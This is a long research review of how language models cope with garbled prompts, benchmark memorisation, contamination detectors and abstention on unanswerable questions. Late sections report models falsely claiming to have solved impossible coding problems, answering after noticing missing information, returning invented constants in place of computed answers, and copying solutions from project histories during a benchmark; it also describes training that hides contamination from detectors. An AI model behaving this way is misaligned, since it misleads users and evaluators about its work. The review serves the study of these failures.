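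### Repair with no benchmark to recall

In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained two small transformers from scratch on number sequences. In some sequences the step grows by one each time, as in 46, 47, 49, 52, 56. Others rise or fall by a fixed amount, or alternate between adding and subtracting. The training sequences contained no errors. For the tests, they replaced 10 to 90 percent of the numbers with zeros or with wrong numbers, but always left the last one intact. When zeros replaced 30 percent of the numbers, the larger model still gave the correct next number 67 percent of the time. When zeros replaced half of them, it was correct 23 percent of the time.

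No test sequence had the same starting number and step as a training sequence, but the two could still overlap. For example, a sequence that starts at 6,540 and rises by 40 mostly repeats one that starts at 6,500 and rises by 40. Even so, the larger model could hardly have stored the 5.9 million numbers in its training data one by one, because it has only about 4 million weights, and all but about 0.7 million of those translate between numbers and hidden states. It must have learned something close to the rules, which would let it calculate the step from any surviving neighbours and apply it to the last number.

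So a model can cope with damaged input without having memorised the item or even having seen damaged input before. But models may not solve garbled LeetCode exercises in the same way, because a number sequence repeats its rule throughout, whereas an exercise may mention the median only once.

Training on damaged input makes a model much better at handling it. Garg and Beck trained the larger model further on sequences with half the numbers replaced by zeros, using the original numbers as the correct answers. Before this, its accuracy fell to 50 percent when about 40 percent of the numbers were damaged. Afterwards, it fell that far only when 90 percent were damaged, which leaves four intact numbers in a list of 40. Accuracy on clean sequences hardly changed, but training with 90 percent damage lowered it to 60 percent. Commercial models were trained on plenty of misspelt text from the web,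 so they have presumably had some similar training already.

### From the damaged positions to the answer

Garg and Beck used patching to find where in the larger model the damage mattered. In the first layer, restoring the clean state at a damaged position changed the score of the correct answer about 20 times as much as restoring it at an intact position. By layers 3 and 4 (counting from 0), restoring intact positions had the larger effect, and restoring damaged ones had almost none. In the last layers, nearly all the effect came from the final position, where the model gives its answer.

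Both ends of this pattern follow largely from how transformers work. At the input, the two runs differ only at the damaged positions, so patching an intact position can't change anything. At the last layer, only the final position affects the next number. The middle layers are more informative. There, the intact positions overtook the damaged ones even when Garg and Beck left out the final position, so the effects of the damage had spread to the rest of the sequence well before the last layer.

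No single layer's attention seems essential for repairing damaged input. When Garg and Beck made all eight heads in one layer attend equally to all preceding tokens, accuracy at 30 percent damage fell from 67 percent to 65 percent, averaged across layers.

Garg and Beck found the same order in five pretrained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters (weights), including Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B. The models answered school science questions from ARC, commonsense questions, and questions about a passage. Garg and Beck deleted words, replaced them with words like "the" and "of", scrambled their inner letters, or inserted irrelevant sentences. Deletion and replacement did the most harm, and irrelevant sentences did the least. The depth at which the intact positions took over varied by task.

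The pretrained models could have succeeded by repairing the text, recalling the original, or doing neither. All three tasks use benchmarks that were public years before most of these models came out, and the study includes no new items for comparison. Garg and Beck also left the answer options intact. One damaged science question reads "an wants to warm or a the by rubbing them", followed by more filler. The options are dry palms, wet palms, and palms covered with oil or lotion. A model could remember the item, work out that the question is about heat from friction, or pick dry palms because the other three are slippery. Garg and Beck would count any of these as a repair. In the passage questions, they tried to protect the words of the answer, so a model could sometimes find them without restoring anything else. The protection wasn't perfect, since one printed example turns "84%" into "and%".

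### Predicting which repairs will fail

Garg and Beck also trained probes to predict failure from the last token's hidden state after the first layer, before the model had written anything. They report a mean AUC (area under the ROC curve) of 0.78. This is the probability that a probe assigns a higher risk of failure to a randomly chosen prompt the model will get wrong than to a randomly chosen prompt it will get right. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. A system could use such a warning to ask for a cleaner copy of the prompt.

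The 0.78 comes from pooling prompts with anywhere from 10 to 100 percent damage, so the probe may partly be measuring how bad the damage is. For the number sequences, Garg and Beck avoided this problem by comparing only sequences with the same amount of damage. The similarity between the damaged run's final state and the clean run's still predicted success, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.95. Successful runs stayed close to the clean state, with a similarity of about 0.95 (1 means the same direction), while in failed runs the similarity fell to about 0.40 by the last layer. In the pretrained models, the gap between successful and failed runs was often small, especially for scrambled letters and irrelevant sentences.

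### How models handle misspelt words

A typo usually breaks a word into unfamiliar tokens. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) reports that when an ordinary word is split artificially, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", the model's internal state for the last piece comes to resemble its state for the whole word. In *Word Form Matters*, Wang and colleagues compared the states for scrambled words and their originals in Llama models. The two states were unrelated in the first layer. By the last layer, they were almost identical if a quarter of the word's inner letters were shuffled, but their similarity reached only about 0.5 if all of them were.

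Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, tested whether models need these rebuilt words. They fed in questions one character at a time, then checked whether the original words could be read from the hidden states. In Gemma 2 9B, 97 percent could, and accuracy on the easier ARC questions fell by only 3.5 points. When they removed each rebuilt word from the states of its own letters, accuracy dropped sharply if they started in the early layers but hardly at all if they started in the late ones. Starting early also alters more layers, which would do some harm whatever they removed. But they also stopped the letters of each word from attending to one another in the first five layers, and the models rebuilt fewer words.

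Rebuilding words doesn't fully explain how models solve damaged problems. Qwen2.5-7B rebuilt 54 percent of the words and Llama 3.2 3B rebuilt 70 percent, yet Qwen lost 2 points of accuracy while Llama lost 36.

Models don't seem to have a separate spelling corrector either, as the neurons that help with typos evidently help with ordinary reading too. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) asked models for the word that fits a definition, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan", and inserted a stray character into the definition. They switched off the 0.5 percent of neurons that responded most specifically to typos. In the smallest Gemma 2 model, accuracy with a typo fell from 86 to 73 percent, but accuracy on clean definitions fell even further, from 100 to 84 percent. Switching off the same number of random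 neurons did little in either case.

A model can also reach the right answer without undoing the damage. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, compared hidden states for clean and misspelt GSM8K problems. In Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, the difference shrank by a third or more across the layers. In Llama 3 8B, it grew for most kinds of damage. Yet Llama kept 87 to 90 percent of its correct answers under three other kinds of typo, while Phi kept 60 to 72 percent. GSM8K is public, so recall may have contributed here too.

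### How models retrieve memorised text

A few words can be enough for a model to recall a memorised passage. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024) traced some memorised paragraphs to a few distinctive tokens near the beginning, and identified an attention head that attends mainly to rare tokens. A similar mechanism could explain how a model gets from "Given a signed 32-bit integ" to "Reverse Integer".

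Later studies suggest that retrieval doesn't depend on one head. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) switched off 729 of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, choosing heads it didn't need to predict Wikipedia text. The model could then continue only 473 training passages word for word for 32 tokens, down from 5,540, while its predictions of Wikipedia text improved slightly. Switching off a different set of heads, chosen with another test, also removed most of the memorised passages. The model had been unusually confident in these passages, where its top choice for the next token led the runner-up by about four times as much as in other text. The paper didn't compare them with equally predictable passages that the model hadn't memorised, so some of that confidence may be because the text was easy to predict.

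Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* that the lower layers were the most involved in memorisation. They studied passages that a model could recite exactly, but a model may store a benchmark answer without storing the full text.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for stored answers in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which could complete many truncated MATH-500 problems. They used a version trained with meaningless rewards, and treated questions as memorised if the model got them wrong before that training and right after it. Restoring the original neuron weights in layers 18 to 20 lowered accuracy on these MATH-500 questions from 98 to 86 percent, but didn't change accuracy on the newer LiveMathBench questions. The original model already solved 78 percent of the MATH-500 questions,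 though they were selected as ones it had got wrong, so the selection can't have been very accurate.

The same team then used a probe in layer 19 to flag likely cases of recall, and weakened 50 neurons only when the probe flagged one. The probe flagged 79 of 128 MATH-500 questions that the model had answered correctly, and the model no longer got 19 of the 128 right. It flagged none of the 30 AIME 2025 problems or the 100 LiveMathBench problems. This is the closest any of these studies comes to detecting recall during an answer, but the problems were undamaged.

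The probe may also have learned to recognise MATH-500 by its style. *Excess Separability* examines this weakness, which affects any probe that compares old items with newer ones. After correcting for differences in the text, it found no sign of contamination in any of its tests, including those on models that researchers had deliberately contaminated. Researchers still don't know whether models have a general internal signal for "seen before".

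Another proposed signal is a single direction in the hidden states that separates reasoning from recall. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) accepts that such a direction can distinguish reasoning questions from factual ones. But a garbled MATH problem is a reasoning question whether or not the model remembers the answer, so the direction wouldn't show whether the model solved it by reasoning or recall.

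There may be no clear boundary between recall and reconstruction. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that models may rebuild memorised passages with the same features they use for all other text. If so, recall and reconstruction would use many of the same parts of the model, and researchers couldn't tell them apart just by finding which parts are active. They would also have to find out where the missing information came from.

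### A test for garbled benchmark problems

Patching could help test whether the model reconstructs damaged words internally. Suppose typos have damaged the word "median" in the LeetCode exercise. A researcher runs the model on a clean version that asks for the maximum, then replaces the states at the damaged word in the garbled run with those at "maximum" from the clean run. If the model now writes a program for the maximum, its answer depends on how it interprets that word, as expected if it reconstructs the word. If it still writes a program for the median, it is getting the information from somewhere else. The researcher would have to replace the states in the early layers, before the damaged word affects other positions, and both words would have to take up the same number of tokens.

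A model that sticks to the median might have recalled the exercise or inferred the median from the rest of the text. To tell which, a researcher needs to control what the model has seen, for example by writing new exercises, adding a random half of them to an open model's training data, and then garbling all of them in the same way. If the model sticks to the original question more often for the exercises it trained on, and the difference is too large to be chance, recall must explain the difference. *Excess Separability* calls this kind of random split the only exact way to make seen and unseen items comparable. The researcher would also have to keep paraphrases and translations of the other half out of the training data, since *LogitTrace* (2025) reports that translations can have the same effect as paraphrases.

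If the damage has deleted a word, there is no position left to patch. The researcher could instead train a probe to detect an arbitrary detail, such as whether the missing distance in a train problem was 120 or 150 kilometres. If the probe can identify the right distance before the model starts writing, but only for problems in the training half, the model has recalled it. The training data should include some problems many times and others only once, because famous LeetCode exercises have many copies on the web and a single copy may leave no detectable trace.

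## Whether slow decay under noise can prove contamination

Sendyka and colleagues propose turning the difference between old and new exercises into a test. A researcher would garble a benchmark at increasing rates, plot a model's decay curve, and read slow decay as a sign that the model had trained on the problems. The test needs only the model's answers, so outsiders could run it on a commercial model whose training data is secret. Early in the paper, the researchers call decay under extreme obfuscation "a practical indicator" of contamination. In the conclusion, they write more cautiously that with only three sets of problems, they can't account for other causes or test a detector.

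### MATH and the choice of measure

The simplest test would flag any problem set whose 50% decay point is above a threshold. Any threshold between 0.29 and 0.70 correctly flags the old LeetCode exercises and clears the new ones, which no model had seen. But it also clears MATH, which has a 50% decay point of 0.19 although it has been public since 2021. A threshold low enough to flag MATH would also flag the new exercises.

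All five models lost half their accuracy at a lower noise level on MATH than on the new exercises. The gap was largest for Claude, which reached that point at 0.14 on MATH and 0.46 on the new exercises, and was only 0.02 for Gemini and GPT-4o-mini. The error ranges for the two sets of problems overlap for each model individually, but not for the average of the five.

Other measures from the same curves lead to different conclusions. MATH looks more contaminated than the old LeetCode exercises when judged by slope, but level with the new ones when judged by the average share of accuracy kept. A researcher who chose the measure after seeing the curves could reach almost any conclusion about MATH. Sendyka and colleagues considered whether the steep early drop meant that MATH was missing from the training data, but rejected the idea because the models still solved some problems at the highest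 rates.

Clearing MATH may not be a mistake, because nobody has established how much of it these five models memorised. Qwen2.5-Math-7B restored more than half of the truncated MATH-500 problems, but a Llama model of similar size restored less than 4 percent. If the Cambridge models were more like Llama, a low decay point might be a roughly accurate measure of memorisation, even if their training data contained the problems.

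The 50% decay point is also a poor way to find a benchmark that a model has partly memorised. Suppose a fifth of the problems that a model solves are stored copies that survive any damage, while the rest decay like the new LeetCode exercises. If s is the share of the rest that the model still solves, it has lost half its accuracy when

0.2 + 0.8s = 0.5

so s is 0.375. Going by the slope for the new exercises, that happens at a rate of about 0.38, compared with 0.29 for a set with no stored copies. A fifth of the score would be recall, yet the decay point would be lower than Claude's on exercises it had never seen.

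The curve in this example drops steeply and then levels off, as it did on MATH. But short texts and easily guessed answers can produce that shape without memorisation, and so can a mix of easy and hard problems. On sentence pairs, models stayed robust on new items they could not have memorised.

### Whether success at extreme noise is a better sign

At very high noise rates, general knowledge of language and programming is no longer enough, so a model that writes a correct program must be using something else. The 122 successes on old exercises and none on new ones are therefore better evidence of contamination than the difference in decay points. A researcher can also check which problems the model still solves, since an average doesn't show this.

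This version of the test works only if answers are hard to guess and the old and new texts have lost about the same amount of information. Even then, failure at extreme noise rates wouldn't show that a model is uncontaminated, because it may retrieve a stored solution only when it sees the original wording. Schaeffer and colleagues contaminated small models with MATH, and those models failed almost completely on reworded problems. If typos had the same effect as rewording, a heavily contaminated model's accuracy would decay faster than a clean one's, the opposite of the Cambridge prediction.

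Evidence from larger models suggests that light typos don't have that effect. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, chose ten models with 3 to 34 billion weights that had passed three contamination checks. They then trained each model on five benchmarks separately, either for one pass mixed with 20,000 other examples or for three passes on the benchmark alone. To measure the effect, they counted the questions on which a model's result changed from wrong to right or the reverse. These are the percentages after the heavier training, with the questions in their original wording, with typos, and in Chinese:

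| Benchmark | Original | Typos | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (harder questions) | 13.0 | 12.2 | 12.0 |
| MMLU | 14.8 | 14.6 | 14.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 31.3 | 30.7 | 30.9 |
| GSM8K | 26.3 | 27.1 | 25.0 |
| RepliQA | 40.3 | 33.4 | 4.1 |

RepliQA gives the clearest result because its questions are about invented people and places, so general knowledge helps little. Typos removed only about a sixth of the effect there, while translation into Chinese removed nearly all of it. On the other benchmarks, the effect was about the same in Chinese, perhaps because the extra training had also changed how the models handled such questions in general.

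Stored answers can therefore survive light typos, as the decay test assumes. But the clean models also got the same result with typos as without them on 87 to 97 percent of questions, so light noise alone would hardly separate seen problems from unseen ones. The study didn't try heavier noise.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that contaminated models also do badly at high sampling temperatures. Temperature controls how often a model picks a token other than the most probable one, and at 0 it never does. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models trained on few copies of MATH, but cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. A model that recites a solution has to get every token right, so one unlucky choice can ruin the answer. A large model that can also solve the problem might recover from a wrong token, so the effect may be much weaker in the models people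 use.

### An audit that looks for improvement under noise

Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, instead check whether noise makes a model more accurate. One copy of a model passes a multiple-choice question to another copy, which has to answer from that message alone. In the clean condition, the first copy passes on the question as fully as it can. In the noisy condition, one or more copies each delete part of the question, reword the rest and add irrelevant material, and the last copy answers from their combined output. Noise shouldn't improve accuracy, so Song and colleagues read any consistent improvement over the clean condition as a sign that scattered clues have reactivated memories of the benchmark. They report such gains in many models, though the size of the gains varies widely.

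The gains could easily have another cause. Several messages together can restore what each one left out, and a model that has read the full question may make the question clearer when rewording it. Song and colleagues allow for some benefit from combining messages but expect it to be small. The clean condition uses only one message, so the comparison changes the number of messages as well as the noise. With 100 questions and several settings for each model, some settings would also beat the clean score by chance. Running the same audit on fresh questions would show how large the gains are without contamination.

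### How the alternatives compare

The most common detectors use token likelihood. If a model has trained on a text, it should find each token more predictable. The usual score, called the loss, averages this over the n tokens of the text:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ log P(token | preceding tokens)

A low loss suggests that the text is familiar, but ordinary wording also lowers the loss. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites evaluations in which it was hard to tell which texts modern models had seen, and small changes in wording could change the result. *LogitTrace* acknowledges that loss-based detectors are often useful when the test item closely matches the training text.

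Likelihood can reveal contamination that has no effect on scores. In most of the models that Schaeffer and colleagues trained, adding a single copy of the MATH test set to the training data lowered the loss on it below the estimated minimum that clean data could reach with unlimited computing power. Scores hardly moved until the training data contained more than ten copies. A decay test could miss contamination this light, but that matters little if the only question is whether the score is inflated.

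Corpus search looks for the problem in the training data itself. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) takes the 50-character string starting at each word of a problem and counts how many of these strings occur in the corpus. A problem is "clean" if fewer than 20 percent do, "dirty" if at least 80 percent do, and "suspicious" in between. Fifty characters cover about eight words, so replacing every eighth word could make a copied problem look clean. When a benchmark has both questions and answers, the search covers only the questions. Finding an item in the data also doesn't prove that it affected the model's answer, as Ulurmak and Kurban point out in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026).

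Performance comparisons need either a reference benchmark or a reference model. Scale AI wrote GSM1K, a new set of arithmetic problems meant to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. According to Ulurmak and Kurban, some leading models did about equally well on both sets, while several versions of the Phi and Mistral models did noticeably worse on the new one. A gap like this can also mean that the new problems are harder. Comparing the likelihoods that two models assign to the same text avoids this ambiguity, because a text that is easy to predict should be easy for both. But this requires a similar model that hasn't seen the benchmark.

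Benchmark writers can make contamination easier to detect later by watermarking their questions. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) did this in *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* by having a model reword the questions while favouring tokens from a secret "green" half of the vocabulary, which changes with the two preceding tokens. A model that trains on the questions picks up a slight preference for green tokens in those contexts. Without that training, about half its predictions should be green, and the chance of getting 550 or more green predictions out of 1,000 would be less than 1 in 1,000.

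Sander and colleagues tested this on models with a billion weights. When contamination had raised accuracy on the easier ARC questions by 5 points, the p-value was below 0.001. This p-value is the probability that a clean model would produce at least as many green tokens, although they describe it as a limit on the probability that the model is clean. The method can't be used for the original MATH and LeetCode problems, which have been public for years without a watermark.

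| Method | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Decay under noise | Answers, and matched unseen problems | Length, difficulty and lucky guesses also shape the curve |
| Token likelihood | The probability of each token | Seen and unseen text can look alike |
| Corpus search | The training data | Misses rewordings and says nothing about their effect |
| Reference benchmark | Answers to old and new problems | Equal difficulty is hard to achieve |
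| Reference model | Token probabilities from both models | A comparable clean model may not exist |
| Watermark | Marked questions and the model's token predictions | Works only if added before release |

### How further training hides contamination

In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues deliberately contaminated models and tried ten detectors on them. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on half the questions from each of six benchmarks, with answers from a stronger reasoning model, and held out the other half. The model averaged 47.2 percent on the benchmarks, compared with 38.4 percent after similar training without the benchmark questions.

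At first, some detectors could tell seen questions from unseen ones. LiRA, which uses a reference model, had an AUC of 0.89, and a detector based on the loss had 0.75. The researchers then trained the model further on clean questions with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. LiRA's AUC fell to 0.80 and the loss detector's to 0.61. After a longer run of 156 steps, the loss detector and two related ones performed close to chance.

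The model still had an advantage from the benchmarks after the shorter run, scoring 45.6 percent, while a clean model with the same reinforcement learning scored 40.5. Wang and colleagues put the remaining advantage at 7.1 points, but their baseline is a clean model that had no reinforcement learning. Using the clean model that did have it gives a fairer figure of about 5 points.

Reinforcement learning had made the model more confident on unseen questions too, so the difference in likelihood shrank. The researchers attribute this mainly to clipping, which limits how far one update can shift the probability of an answer. Without clipping, the AUC of the loss fell by 0.02 instead of 0.14.

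Contaminating a finished reasoning model left even less trace. Training on benchmark questions raised the average score of a distilled DeepSeek model with 8 billion weights from 48.4 to 60.1 percent. Across four such models, LiRA's average AUC ranged from 0.52 to 0.66. The models' confidence had risen about as much on unseen questions as on the ones they had trained on.

The study didn't include the Cambridge test. The closest method it tested compares the likelihood of a text with that of slightly altered versions, and it did no better than guessing even before reinforcement learning. The decay test might do better because it measures correct answers, and the scores stayed inflated after the likelihood signal had faded. But reinforcement learning could also help a model solve damaged problems it has never seen, which would narrow the difference between the curves.

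### An experiment that could settle the question

Sendyka and colleagues suggest repeating their analysis on datasets that researchers have deliberately included in or left out of training. A good version would start with several hundred new problems whose answers are hard to guess, randomly assigned to groups that appear 0, 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 times in a model's training data. Random assignment would make the groups similar in length, difficulty and style. These counts cover the range over which the effect of contamination on the small models' MATH scores grew from almost nothing to its maximum.

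Schaeffer and colleagues trained a separate model for each dose. They mention a cheaper design by Bordt and colleagues, which they call messier. It trains one model on different groups of test problems, each at a different dose. The single model has an advantage for a decay test because its general tolerance of noise is the same for every group. But training on one problem may help the model with another, so each group should cover a wide range of topics.

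At each noise rate, the researchers would take the problems the model solves when the text is clean and calculate the share it still solves. If that share were 5 percent for unseen problems and 20 percent for memorised ones, they would need about 75 such problems in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. The Cambridge sets had 20 problems each, and the models couldn't solve all of them even when the text was clean.

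They would also have to choose the measure and the noise rates before seeing the results. Typos, deletion and truncation each need their own curve. A set of similar problems with no solution would be another useful control, and Sendyka and colleagues recommend one for important benchmarks in general. A model that gives the original problem's answer to one of these is not using the text it was given.

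The experiment should include several model families, because one family may read typos better than another. The researchers could set a threshold using some families and check it on the rest. They would then need to repeat the test after reinforcement learning.

Deliberate copies are more uniform than real contamination, which includes forum discussions, translations and partial solutions, so the next step would be to test a model with searchable training data, such as OLMo. Researchers could compare old benchmark problems that occur often in its data with equally long and difficult ones that don't seem to occur. If survival under noise rises with the number of copies in both experiments, and unseen problems rarely survive in any family, slow decay would be good evidence of contamination. If survival rises only at 1,000 copies, the test would miss most of the contamination that affects scores.

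### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, a major benchmark, in February 2026 because of contamination. The evidence came from specific details that models could not have worked out. The best score on the benchmark had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. In some, the tests required a particular function name that the task description never mentioned.

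Flawed tests of this kind can reveal contamination by accident. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them depended on a parameter, `edit_only`, that was not mentioned in the task. The model's reasoning included the detail that the Django software had added this parameter around version 4.1. To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question each of three models for up to 15 turns per task. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a programmer's comment from one of the original fixes.

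OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. It didn't estimate how many points contamination had added, and the flawed tests were an equally important reason for its decision. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a results page from a research institute, also labels the benchmark flawed.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination there, but it has since withdrawn that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, and estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly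 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Those models found the answers during the test, so even a model with clean training data could have done the same.

### Recall on old problems and proofs of new ones

A model that recalls old benchmark problems may still be able to solve problems nobody has solved. If it proves an open conjecture, it can't have recalled the proof from its training data, because no one had found one. It would presumably still recall known theorems and techniques, as a mathematician does.

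A contaminated model may still be able to solve the problems, because a model will often use a stored answer whether or not it could have worked the answer out. Similarly, a student who has seen the exam paper may still be the best in the class, but the exam can no longer show it. A contaminated score is therefore weak evidence either that a model has the ability or that it lacks it.

A new proof also doesn't make old scores reliable. Two models may score differently on MATH because one was trained on more copies of the problems, even if both can do research mathematics. A benchmark score should estimate how often a model will solve unfamiliar problems, and a single proof doesn't show how often that will happen.

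## Whether models say that a problem is unreadable

When a model can only guess what a request means, it can answer as if the request were clear, state its guess and answer, ask what the user meant, or decline. The best choice depends on how likely the guess is to be right and how much harm a wrong guess would do.

Suppose a user types "Wriet a fucntion that retruns the medain of a lits". The meaning is obvious, so asking about it would waste the user's time. But if a dictation program drops a number and the request reads "Write a script that deletes all backups older than days", a model might fill in 30, a common choice. If the user had said 365, the script would run without an error and delete eleven months of backups that the user wanted to keep.

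If p is the probability that the guess is right, a silent guess makes sense when

(1 − p) × cost of a wrong guess < cost of asking

A 95 percent chance of being right is enough for the median function, because the user will notice a mistake and try again, but not for a script that destroys data, since asking first takes only a few seconds. Stating the guess ("I assumed 30 days") works if someone reads the reply before running the script, but not if an agent runs it immediately. Declining is best when too little of the request is left to ask a useful question.

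The best reply to the garbled median exercise is probably a program plus a line identifying the exercise the model inferred. Sendyka and colleagues don't report how often the models added such a line.

### Questions that nobody can answer

Most research on this problem uses readable questions with something missing, not garbled text. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. They counted a reply as an abstention if it avoided a definite answer, whether by admitting ignorance, adding a caveat or asking for details. In their opening example, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

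The models almost always declined to answer one set of questions whose answers nobody knows, but almost never declined on a set of medical questions with missing patient details. Size hardly mattered, since the Llama model with 405 billion weights did about as well on average as the one with 8 billion.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, removed one number from each of 582 GSM8K problems and checked by hand that nobody could still solve them. In one original problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the question is how far he runs in total. Without any one of those numbers, the answer could be anything. These are the results for some of the models, with lengths in tokens:

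| Model | Abstained when a number was missing (%) | Reply length, number missing | Reply length, complete problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.9 | 202 | 212 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 44.0 | 219 | 246 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-32B (reasoning) | 24.6 | 2,302 | 519 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 16.5 | 3,246 | 1,226 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 23.7 | 1,516 | 384 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 55.7 | 838 | 348 |

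The models did much better when Fan and colleagues attached questions to the wrong stories, for example by describing Paco's cookies and then asking how many pencils "she" has. GPT-4o abstained on 96 percent of these problems and DeepSeek-R1 on 84 percent. Garbled text may be more like these mismatched problems, because the damage is obvious, whereas a problem with one number removed looks complete.

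These scores measure only whether a model abstained, not how many of the definite answers matched the original problem's answer. Such matches would have been a sign of recall.

Models did even worse on the 32 unsolvable problems in RoR-Bench, the Chinese collection of altered puzzles, such as which way the smoke of an electric locomotive blows. No model recognised more than 15 percent of them as unsolvable. Yan and colleagues then told the models to take the text literally and showed them another unsolvable problem with its answer. GPT-4.5's recognition rate rose from 13 to 58 percent and o1's from 14 to 41, but DeepSeek-R1's rose only from 3 to 11. The example indicates that the test includes unsolvable problems, and without it a model has little evidence of that.

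### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

Models sometimes write that a question lacks information and then answer it anyway. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, used a model to read the reasoning of two open reasoning models on questions with missing information. A distilled DeepSeek model mentioned the gap in 45 percent of cases but abstained in only 19 percent. Qwen3-30B mentioned it in 53 percent and abstained in 21 percent. When either model mentioned the gap but didn't abstain, it assumed a value and gave a definite answer.

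*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but often don't indicate this in their answers. Garg and Beck trained probes to tell damaged prompts from clean ones, and the probes were nearly perfect from the earliest layers of all five pretrained models, with AUCs of about 0.96 to 1.00. This doesn't show that the models used that information, but it makes it very unlikely that they fail to mention the damage because they have no internal trace of it.

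Newer models still have this problem. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (2026) describes tests showing that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, working as coding agents, can recognize that a problem is impossible and still claim to have solved it. This is more serious than a wrong answer to a school problem because someone may build on the reported solution.

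### What reasoning training does

Reasoning training, as developers have usually done it, makes models worse at abstaining. The best evidence comes from pairs of models that differ only in this training. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were made from, and the reasoning versions abstained 24 percent less on average. They did worse even on mathematics and science, which such training emphasises. When one of them was allowed to reason for longer, it answered solvable problems more accurately but was no better at abstaining, and sometimes worse.

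*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared six such pairs, with 4 to 32 billion weights. Again, the reasoning versions were worse at abstaining relative to how well they answered. The prompt warned every model that information might be missing. The reasoning models usually mentioned the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning, then kept going.

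The researchers also gave 24 of the questions to people and analysed the responses of 83 participants. People recognised unanswerable questions more reliably than the models and spent about as long on them as on answerable ones. But the participants saw examples first and then chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", which is easier than questioning a problem unprompted.

The way developers reward models probably explains much of the harm. If a model earns one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, abstaining never earns anything, so any guess with a chance of being right is worth making. Gu and colleagues changed this by training models on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. Abstaining earned a point on an unanswerable question and lost one on an answerable question, while a wrong answer earned nothing. Let q be the probability that a question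 is unanswerable, and suppose the model gets 90 percent of answerable questions right. Abstaining then earns more on average if

2q − 1 > 0.9 × (1 − q)

which is true when q is above about 0.66. Under these rules, a model that is only fairly suspicious of a question still does better by answering. Even so, the training tripled Qwen's abstention rate, from 21 to 64 percent. Reasoning training can therefore help, provided that the training problems include some that have no answer.

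Other training choices also seem to matter a lot. According to Arena, a site that compares models, BullshitBench has tested more than 80 models on 100 questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics. Each question uses professional vocabulary but rests on a meaningless premise. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 and 4.6 models challenged the premise far more often than any other company's. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that models typically accepted such questions at least half the time until the third quarter of 2025, while later Claude models pushed back more than 70 percent of the time. One of the three models that graded the replies was a Claude model, which may have favoured its own family's style, though the score averages all three. The questions are also legible, so a model that rejects them might still silently guess at a garbled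 exercise.

### Invented answers to Project Euler problems

Project Euler is a website with about a thousand mathematical programming problems, each with a single number as its answer. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks*, Adikari and Herath (2026) asked three inexpensive models (Gemini Flash 3, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5) to write a Java method for each of 992 problems. They told the models to submit their first attempt without checking it, and not to insert known answers.

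Of the 7,593 methods that the models wrote across eight set-ups, 2,913 didn't compute an answer. Many of these returned a fixed number instead. For problems 1 to 100, 44.3 percent of these numbers matched the published answers. From problem 401 onwards, only 0.1 percent did, so the models made up nearly all of them.

The models had the full problem statements in plain text, without images or formatting, although a few problems may have lost a diagram that mattered. This case therefore shows what these models did when they had to answer a problem they hadn't solved, rather than eager pattern matching on damaged text. They made up a number and returned it in the same form as a correct answer.

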